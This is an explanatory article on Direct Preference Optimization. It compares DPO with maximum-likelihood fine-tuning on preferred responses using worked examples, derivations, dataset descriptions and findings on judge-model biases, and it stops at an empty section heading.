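# Direct Preference Optimization and maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on preference data: how DPO works and when it underperforms

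## What are preference data, and which two likelihoods can be trained on them?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train on such judgements. Each judgement is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, the response a judge labelled better (the chosen response) and the one the judge labelled worse (the rejected response).

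A simpler way to use the same pairs is to discard the rejected responses and train the model to reproduce the chosen ones. Rafailov and colleagues did this as a baseline, which they called Preferred-FT. It seems to waste half the data, but how much the rejected responses are worth is a hard question. The question is harder to discuss because both methods count as maximum likelihood, even though they maximise the likelihood of different things.

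### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, depending on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30 sum to about −4.6. Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long response has a low log-probability however good it is. Training depends on how the response's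 probability changes relative to another quantity.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model's parameters to maximise the summed log-probability of a body of text. Pretraining uses an enormous corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses a much smaller set of example responses from any source. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) calls SFT the behaviourist approach because the model can, for example, imitate good summaries without anyone having to state what makes a summary good. DPO usually starts from the SFT model and measures every change in probability relative to a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of that SFT model.

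To express how far a whole distribution has moved from the reference, the field uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If only two responses are possible, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. Exchanging the two models gives 0.51, so the order of the arguments matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that maximum-likelihood training on a corpus amounts to minimising the divergence with the data as the first argument and the model as the second. The penalty in RLHF has the trained model as the first argument.

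### From labels to scores

A label records only which response won. To get from labels to something a model can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

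The first response wins 73% of the time whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11, because only the gap between them matters. A gap of 3 raises the figure to 95%. Anything that adds equally to both scores for the same prompt therefore cancels, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. It is a strong assumption that the win rate depends only on the gap. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that the assumption is not reasonable when labels from many different raters are pooled, as they always are at scale, but still uses it for most of the analysis.

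RLHF uses these scores in three steps. The developer first makes an SFT model. Next comes a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and the developer fits it so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded labels the highest possible probability. In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), pushes the language model towards

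$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for this penalty. It deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the model's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. They also found that when the penalty was too weak, heavy optimisation made the reward model's scores anti-correlated with what people preferred. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in tasks where labelers judged only style.

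DPO starts from the same objective but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

### Two senses of likelihood

"Maximum likelihood on preference data" can now mean either of two things. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Fine-tuning on chosen responses maximises

$$\sum \log \pi(y_w\mid x),$$

the likelihood of the chosen text. Fitting a reward model maximises

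$$\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

the likelihood of the labels. In the second case both texts are simply given, and the thing to predict is the judge's verdict.

The literature describes both kinds of training as maximising likelihood. Stiennon and colleagues describe ordinary supervised training as "maximizing the likelihood of human-written text", while *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes DPO as maximising the log-likelihood of the preference data. Both descriptions are correct, but they refer to different likelihoods. DPO, like the reward model, is fitted to the preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues present their loss as a maximum-likelihood objective for those labels, in which a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities replaces the reward model's score.

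The likelihood of the preference label and the likelihood of the chosen response can move in opposite directions. Swamy and colleagues point out that, if one ignores the reference model, DPO is a classification problem in which a response's log-probability serves as its score. In this simplified version, if a model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, the gap of 2 implies a probability of 88% for the recorded label. If training then moves the two log-probabilities to −45 and −60, the label becomes nearly certain, but the chosen response becomes about 150 times less probable. Fine-tuning on chosen responses could instead raise the chosen response to −30 and, because the two responses share much of their wording, raise the rejected one to −31. The chosen response would then be far more probable, but the probability of the label would fall from 88% to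 73%.

So comparing DPO with likelihood training on the chosen responses means comparing the two likelihoods, whereas DPO and RLHF are two ways of using the second. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same model under idealised conditions (perfect optimisation, and reward models and language models that can represent the same functions).

### Two classic datasets

Much of the evidence on DPO comes from two collections of human comparisons. The older one uses Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary labeled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, filtered about three million posts down to 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. According to their appendix, some 28,000 comparisons set the poster's own summary against a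 model's. In the rest, models wrote both summaries. Some of these models had only supervised training, and others had been trained with RLHF.

The judges were paid labelers from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms. The researchers trained them, kept in touch with them throughout, and dismissed the weakest. Two labelers still agreed on only 72% of the comparisons in the training data, where chance would give 50%. On a subset with summaries from one small supervised model, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so carelessness does not explain the disagreement. In one pair, chosen by the researchers for its difficulty, the post is from a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. In the first summary, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says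 in the post. The second is accurate but misses the essence of the post. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

If all pairs were equally hard and labelers erred independently, 72% agreement would correspond to each labeler giving the majority verdict about 83% of the time, or a Bradley-Terry gap of roughly 1.6. Most pairs received only one label, so a method that drives the probability of every recorded label towards 100% also fits a fair number of labeling errors.

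Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built the second collection at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, and at each turn chose between two responses. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* response, so training a harmless model requires reversing that label. There are about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The dataset's entries are comparisons, typically about four per conversation, although Rafailov and colleagues describe it as 170,000 dialogues.

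Here the labels are noisier. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data, and Bai and colleagues vetted workers by the quality of their writing but did not filter them for agreement. In a later check on about 320 examples, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for summaries. That is low for a dataset that already excludes every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, although the researchers suspected that the sample was poor. They had told workers to reward honesty but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

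### Win rates and their judges

Researchers usually compare two trained models by their win rates. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a stated comparison response, so it depends as much on the comparison response as on the judge. In the DPO experiments, the comparison response was the Reddit poster's own summary for TL;DR and the chosen response from the test data for the Anthropic dialogues, so a 60% win rate on TL;DR is not equivalent to the same rate on the dialogues.

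Human judging is slow and expensive, so most researchers now use another language model as the judge. The judge model receives the prompt, the two responses and some instructions, and returns a verdict or a probability. The AlpacaEval benchmark does this for 805 prompts, with the two responses in random order, and averages the probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50% by construction.

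Rafailov and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4, against people. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when instructed to judge both conciseness and coverage of the important points, but 47% of the time when instructed to judge coverage alone, so the wording of the prompt determined which method came out ahead. It is somewhat reassuring that, with the first prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on individual comparisons about as often as people agreed with each other (67% and 65%). With the second prompt, however, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

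Length is the best-documented bias of language-model judges. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or detailed, changing nothing else. Its win rate against its own ordinary responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. A training method that makes a model wordier can therefore raise its win rate a great deal without improving anything else. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where human users vote. However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions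 alone could still move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Length also affects human judgments. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it, the human preference for their RLHF summaries over the posters' own fell by about five percentage points.

Newer judges show the bias in some tests but not others. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on ordinary pairs of answers and found almost no correlation between difference in length and verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built fifty pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so that an unbiased judge should call a tie. On these pairs, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, although both were among the 21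 judges with near-zero correlations. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may also be better or worse, which can hide a preference for padding. Soumik's pairs are few, but they test for that preference more directly, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond the single set of instructions they used.

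Norman and colleagues found that some current judge models also still favour a response because of its position, so careful evaluators collect each verdict twice, with the order swapped the second time. In Soumik's tests, formatting had a larger effect than length. Thirty pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points. Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

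## What does a model learn from fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone?

Fine-tuning on chosen responses applies the ordinary training loss of a language model to one half of each preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w\mid x)\big],\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The rejected response $y_l$ appears in neither expression, and every chosen response has the same weight, regardless of how good the rejected response was or how much better the chosen one was.

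At each position, a training step raises the model's score for the token that the chosen response contains, in proportion to 1 minus that token's probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its own probability. Over many examples these pushes cancel once the model gives each token the frequency with which it occurs at that point in chosen responses. For whole responses, write $p_w$ for the distribution of chosen responses. The loss then splits into two parts:

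$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=H(p_w)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first part is the entropy of the chosen responses, which doesn't depend on the model, so training can shrink only the second. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training ends when the model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, so its responses are no better on average than the chosen ones. If a mediocre response makes up 10% of the chosen responses to a prompt, the trained model will write it 10% of the time.

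### When one model wrote both responses

Suppose that a single model μ wrote both responses in each pair, as independent draws for the same prompt. A response $y$ can become the chosen one in two ways: μ draws it first and it beats the second draw, or μ draws it second and it beats the first. Each has a probability of μ(y) times the chance that $y$ beats a fresh draw from μ, so

$$p_w(y\mid x)=2\,\mu(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

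*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives this optimum without the constant. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives it with the constant, for a judge who picks one of any number of candidates. For pairs, the constant is 2 because a draw from μ beats another draw half the time on average.

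Since a response's chance of winning cannot exceed 1, fine-tuning can at most double its probability under μ. If μ writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, the fine-tuned model will write it at most about twice in a thousand, however much the judges like it. Decreases have no such limit, and a response that beats only 5% of its rivals falls to a tenth of its former probability. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses is therefore much better at suppressing bad responses than at promoting rare good ones.

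The total movement is also small. Assume that labels are noiseless, so the better response always wins, that there are no ties, and that μ almost never writes the same response twice. Let $u$ be the share of μ's draws that a response beats. Under μ, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while among chosen responses it has density $2u$. The divergence between the two is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_w\,\|\,\mu)=\int_0^1 2u\,\log(2u)\,du=\log 2-\tfrac12\approx 0.19$$

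in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this value is an upper limit, which models approach when repeated draws are unlikely. Label noise lowers it further, because upsets make the chosen responses look more like μ's ordinary output. For comparison, when Rafailov and colleagues trained models with PPO to write positive film reviews, they set targets of 3 to 12 nats for the divergence from the reference model.

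A small divergence can still produce a visible improvement if μ's responses vary enough in quality. Each of μ's responses has some probability of beating another response drawn from μ. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the fine-tuned model's win rate against μ is 50% plus twice the variance of this probability across μ's responses. With noiseless labels, the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12, so the win rate is two thirds. If all of μ's responses are equally good, the variance is zero and the win rate stays at 50%. Zhang and Ranganath checked the formula on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using one judge model both to relabel the training pairs and to score the results. The win rates they observed after fine-tuning on the chosen responses were close to the expected ones.

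These results assume unlimited data. A real dataset often has only one or two chosen responses per prompt, and a model that trains on them for long enough can memorise them, which raises their probability far more than twofold. On new prompts, the model can only apply patterns it learned across the dataset.

### Two responses, A and B

The smallest possible case is useful for comparing methods. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, that μ writes each with a probability of 0.5, and that judges prefer A to B 75% of the time. A quarter of all pairs then consist of A twice and a quarter of B twice, and in these the label makes no difference. The other half contain one of each, and A wins three quarters of them. The share of A among chosen responses is

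$$0.25+0.5\times 0.75=0.625$$

Fine-tuning on chosen responses therefore converges to a probability of 0.625 for A, 1.25 times its starting value. The divergence from μ is about 0.03 nats. The new model wins 53% of the time against μ, whereas a model that always answered A would win 62.5%. Even with a clear preference among the judges and unlimited data, the model gives the worse answer more than a third of the time. Under DPO, the result for the same pairs depends on β.

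### When the responses come from another writer

The optimum of this loss doesn't depend on the starting model. Training moves the model toward whoever wrote the preferred responses, which can make it much better or much worse. In a toy simulation in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024), imitating a strong teacher beat learning from preferences between a weak student's own attempts.

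Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred responses in both situations. For summarisation, they started from an SFT model similar to one that had written summaries for the comparisons, and fine-tuning it on the chosen summaries did not improve it significantly. For the Anthropic dialogues, there was no SFT model, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses, which much larger assistants had written. This made those responses typical of the model's own output, and they used the fine-tuned model as the reference model for DPO.

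The independence assumption also fails when the two responses in a pair have different sources. Sharma and colleagues, for example, paired one response from a teacher model with one from the student, because this gave better results than two responses from the student. If the teacher wrote $y_1$ from a distribution $\mu_1$ and the student wrote $y_2$ from $\mu_2$, the chosen responses follow

$$p_w(y)=\mu_1(y)\,\Pr(y\text{ beats a draw from }\mu_2)+\mu_2(y)\,\Pr(y\text{ beats a draw from }\mu_1)$$

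If each pair contains one response from a teacher and one from the student, and the teacher's always wins, the preferred responses follow the teacher's distribution. A response can still be at most twice as likely among the preferred responses as under the average of the two writers' distributions, but there is no limit relative to the student's distribution alone. The TL;DR comparisons between a poster's own summary and a model's also pair responses from two different writers.

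Selecting pairs can also break the assumption. A developer might sensibly discard pairs of identical responses, which in the example with A and B would raise the share of A among the chosen responses from 0.625 to 0.75. The effect can be much larger. If μ produces A only 10% of the time and A always wins, A's share is 19% with independent pairs but 100% after discarding, because every remaining pair contains A. Exact duplicates are rare among long responses, but developers also discard pairs for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, discarded those for which the worker had only the weakest preference. Overlapping pairs don't cause this problem. For the film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues drew four continuations per prompt and formed all six possible pairs. The best continuation is chosen three times, the second twice and the third once, which on average gives the same distribution as separate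 pairs.

### Best-of-N filtering

Fine-tuning on preferred responses is more effective when those responses are selected more strictly. In best-of-N filtering, also known as rejection sampling, a model writes N responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes on the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) distinguishes this from best-of-N sampling at inference time, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

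Choosing the preferred response from a noiseless pair is best-of-N sampling with N = 2. With more candidates, a response can become up to N times as likely as under the original model. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence from the original model can reach log N − (N−1)/N, and the win rate against it can reach N/(N+1). For N = 16, these are about 1.8 nats and 94%. In the example with A and B, a reward model that always scores A higher selects B only when all N draws are B, so four draws raise A's probability to 94%.

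*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) connects this to RLHF by showing that the best-of-N distribution exactly optimises a KL-penalised objective. The reward in that objective is, apart from a small correction, the logarithm of the share of responses that a given response matches or beats. The coefficient on the penalty is 1/(N−1), so drawing more candidates has the same effect as lowering β. The paper also points out that filtering can compound, because the best of two draws from a best-of-two model is equivalent to the best of four draws from the original. Filtering with noisy human labels also compounds, but more slowly. If the developer collects fresh pairs from the updated model each time, the share of A in the example rises from 0.625 to 0.74 after a second round and 0.84 after a third. Ferbach and colleagues prove that under the Bradley-Terry model this process converges on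 the highest-scoring responses and eliminates all variation in the score.

A model can still turn out poorly when its target distribution is good. Sessa and colleagues trained models to match the best of eight summaries of news articles. The model trained only to imitate the selected summaries reached lower reward ranks than models trained with the reverse divergence, either alone or combined with imitation. Training estimates the reverse divergence from the model's own responses. Imitation heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to any response in the data, so a model that cannot match the data exactly tends to spread its probability too widely.

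Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a larger gap on a synthetic counting task where a program can check every answer. He sampled 192 answers to each of 100 problems from Qwen3-4B-Base and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. Ideally, this would produce a model that always answers the training problems correctly. On new problems, the fine-tuned model scored 66–70% when it always took the most likely next token, depending on the training set, against 67% before training. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with an algorithm that also learns from wrong answers, reached 74–79%. Three rounds of filtering, each sampling from the latest model, recovered about 30% of the difference on one of the problem sets. The correct answers came mostly from easy problems. In the mixed-difficulty set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers.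 The experiment covers one task and one small model, but bad labels cannot explain the weak result because the filter was perfect.

### Pushing the rejected response down

An obvious way to use the rejected responses is to lower their probability directly. Unlikelihood training does this. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position they added a penalty to the usual loss for a set of unwanted tokens $c$, such as words that had already occurred:

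$$-\log p(y_t)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{c}\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

The penalty on an unwanted token is 0.69 when its probability is 0.5 but only 0.01 when its probability is 0.01, so making an already unlikely token even less likely barely reduces the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues tried a version for preference pairs, in which training maximises

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

with α between 0 and 1. The second term has no floor. The log-probability of the chosen response can rise no higher than zero, but that of the rejected response can fall forever, and a fall from −60 to −80 earns as much as a fall from −20 to −40.

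In the example with A and B, a moderate α gives a stable result. At α = 0.5, the model settles at a probability of 0.875 for A, but at 0.6 or above, the objective drives B's probability to zero. The problem is worse with real data, because a long rejected response usually occurs once and is never the chosen response in another pair. No training example then raises its probability, so for any positive α the objective keeps improving as that probability shrinks.

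Rafailov and colleagues used unlikelihood training for film reviews but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its output was mostly meaningless. Their sample summaries of Reddit posts consist largely of the word "when" repeated dozens of times, even though unlikelihood training was invented to reduce repetition. They attribute this to minimising likelihood without constraint. A plausible explanation is that rejected summaries are mostly fluent English about the right post, so training a model to keep making them less likely eventually makes fluent English less likely too.

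The objective contains no reference model, but subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities would not be enough to fix it. They are constants during training, so they drop out of the gradient, and training would lower the rejected response's probability as strongly as before. This pressure has to weaken as the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities grows. Rafailov and colleagues credit DPO's stability to a weight on each pair that has this effect, and report that a version of DPO without the weight can degenerate in the same way.

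## How does the DPO loss work?

The weight that keeps DPO stable follows from how Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss. They started from the objective that RLHF maximises, worked out which model maximises it, and found a loss for training towards that model directly on preference pairs.

### The best model for a given reward

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The divergence is itself an average over the trained model's responses, so the two terms merge:

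$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the quantity $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. The only obstacle is that this quantity does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ fixes that:

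$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The expression to minimise is then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on π, the minimum is where the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. The best model's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that they sum to 1. This formula is older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning papers for it from as early as 2007.

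In the earlier example with two responses, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and judges prefer A 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference rate means a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.10. If A has a reward of 1.10, B has a reward of 0, and β is 1, the multipliers are 3 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to $Z$ = 2, so π* gives A a probability of 0.75. Fine-tuning on chosen responses converged to 0.625.

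Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real text, because the sum runs over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>235</sup> 50-token responses. RLHF avoids the sum by sampling responses and using reinforcement learning to move towards π*.

### From the optimum to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues instead used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

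$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The optimal model therefore determines the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. In the example, the first term is 0.41 for A and −0.69 for B, each below its true reward by log Z, which is 0.69.

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so when this expression replaces the rewards, the unknown term cancels:

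$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

What remains are the probabilities of two particular responses, which are easy to compute for any language model. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of π* and adjusts its parameters θ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible:

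$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of the response to the reference model's. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is −log σ(margin). This is the loss of a reward model whose score is the implicit reward. Lambert notes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often miss this and think DPO trains the language model without a reward model.

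Writing the reward in this form loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be turned into an implicit reward by adding the right constant for each prompt, and that only one constant per prompt works. Adding these constants changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal model.

DPO predicts the label of a given pair, so its target also does not depend on which pairs the dataset contains, provided the model is flexible enough to fit them all. In the example, discarding pairs of identical responses raised fine-tuning's target from 0.625 to 0.75. With β = 1, DPO's target is 0.75 in both cases, because a pair of identical responses always has a margin of zero and contributes nothing to training.

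### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows what training does to the model:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as fine-tuning on chosen responses does. The next term lowers the log-probability of the rejected response with equal weight. Where the two responses begin with the same words, the two terms cancel on those words, so DPO trains only on the words from the first difference onwards.

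Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives a sample pair in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". If each answer is one token, fine-tuning on the chosen answer raises the score for "blue" and lowers the scores for all other tokens in the vocabulary. DPO raises the score for "blue", lowers the score for "green" by the same amount and doesn't change the others. In a real model, many responses depend on the same parameters, so the two changes need not be equal and opposite, and the probability of the chosen response often falls.

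The remaining factor, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$, is the weight, which equals 1 minus the probability of the recorded label under the implicit rewards. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.95 when the margin is −3 and 0.05 when it is 3. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the opposite order to their label therefore dominate the update, while pairs with a large positive margin contribute little. Mislabeled pairs are likely to get large weights, because a model that has learned what judges usually prefer will rank the two responses in the opposite order to the label.

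Without the weight, the gradient would be that of unlikelihood training with α = 1. An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with its signs reversed, which would concentrate training on the pairs the model already orders correctly. The formula in the paper's main text and Lambert's derivation are both correct.

The reference model's probabilities enter the gradient only through the weight, so they affect how quickly each pair's gradient shrinks but never pull the trained model back. Conflicting labels can stop the margin from growing. If judges prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons, the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel when the margin is log 3, which is the Bradley-Terry gap. Most TL;DR pairs have only one label, so any opposing gradient has to come from other pairs.

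### One update in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −65. DPO starts from a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whichever response has the higher probability under the reference model.

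If an update, much larger than a real training step, moves the two log-probabilities to −62 and −75, the implicit reward of the chosen response becomes 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, and that of the rejected one becomes 0.1 × (−10) = −1.0. The margin is then 0.8, and the DPO loss falls to 0.371. The loss for fine-tuning on chosen responses, which is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, rises from 60 to 62 because that response is now about seven times less probable.

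The two losses can also disagree in the opposite direction. The last column of the table shows an update that raises both responses.

| | Before | Both responses fall | Both responses rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen response | −60 | −62 | −50 |
| Log-probability of rejected response | −65 | −75 | −53 |
| Implicit reward of chosen response | 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Implicit reward of rejected response | 0 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
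| Margin | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.798 |
| Weight on the pair's next update | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Negative log-likelihood of chosen response | 60 | 62 | 50 |

In the last column, the model still assigns the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one, by 3 units. The margin is negative because this gap was 5 units under the reference model, and DPO rewards only improvement over the reference model. A model's probabilities and its implicit rewards can therefore rank the same pair differently. The "accuracy" in the training logs of Hugging Face's trainer is the share of pairs with a positive margin, not the share in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability.

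The DPO loss is also the same for all updates that produce the same margin. Raising the chosen response's log-probability from −60 to −52 and leaving the rejected one's at −65 would again give a margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.371, but the chosen response would be about 22,000 times as probable as after the first update.

### The recipe

Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which the developer samples two responses per prompt from the SFT model, has people label which is better, and minimises the DPO loss with the SFT model as the reference. In practice, developers usually want to reuse existing preference data. If the SFT model that wrote the responses is available, it serves as the reference. If it isn't, as with the Anthropic dialogues, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as both the starting point and the reference, to bring the reference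 closer to the unknown model that wrote the data. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, recommends the same fine-tuning step for public datasets such as UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses.

Likelihood training is therefore often a stage of DPO as well as an alternative to it, which affects how to interpret comparisons of the two. On the Anthropic dialogues, the DPO model is the Preferred-FT model after additional training. On TL;DR, both methods started from the same SFT model, so the comparison is closer to one between alternatives.

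The step is easy to skip because Hugging Face's trainer uses the initial model as the reference by default, even if that model has never trained on responses like those in the data.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for TL;DR, with 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate that rose to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. According to Lambert, DPO caught on only after people worked out suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates. The open model Zephyr-β then popularised it in October 2023, five months after the paper. Developers used DPO to train Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 in 2024, and were still using it or variants of it for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 in 2025.

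### Memory and computation

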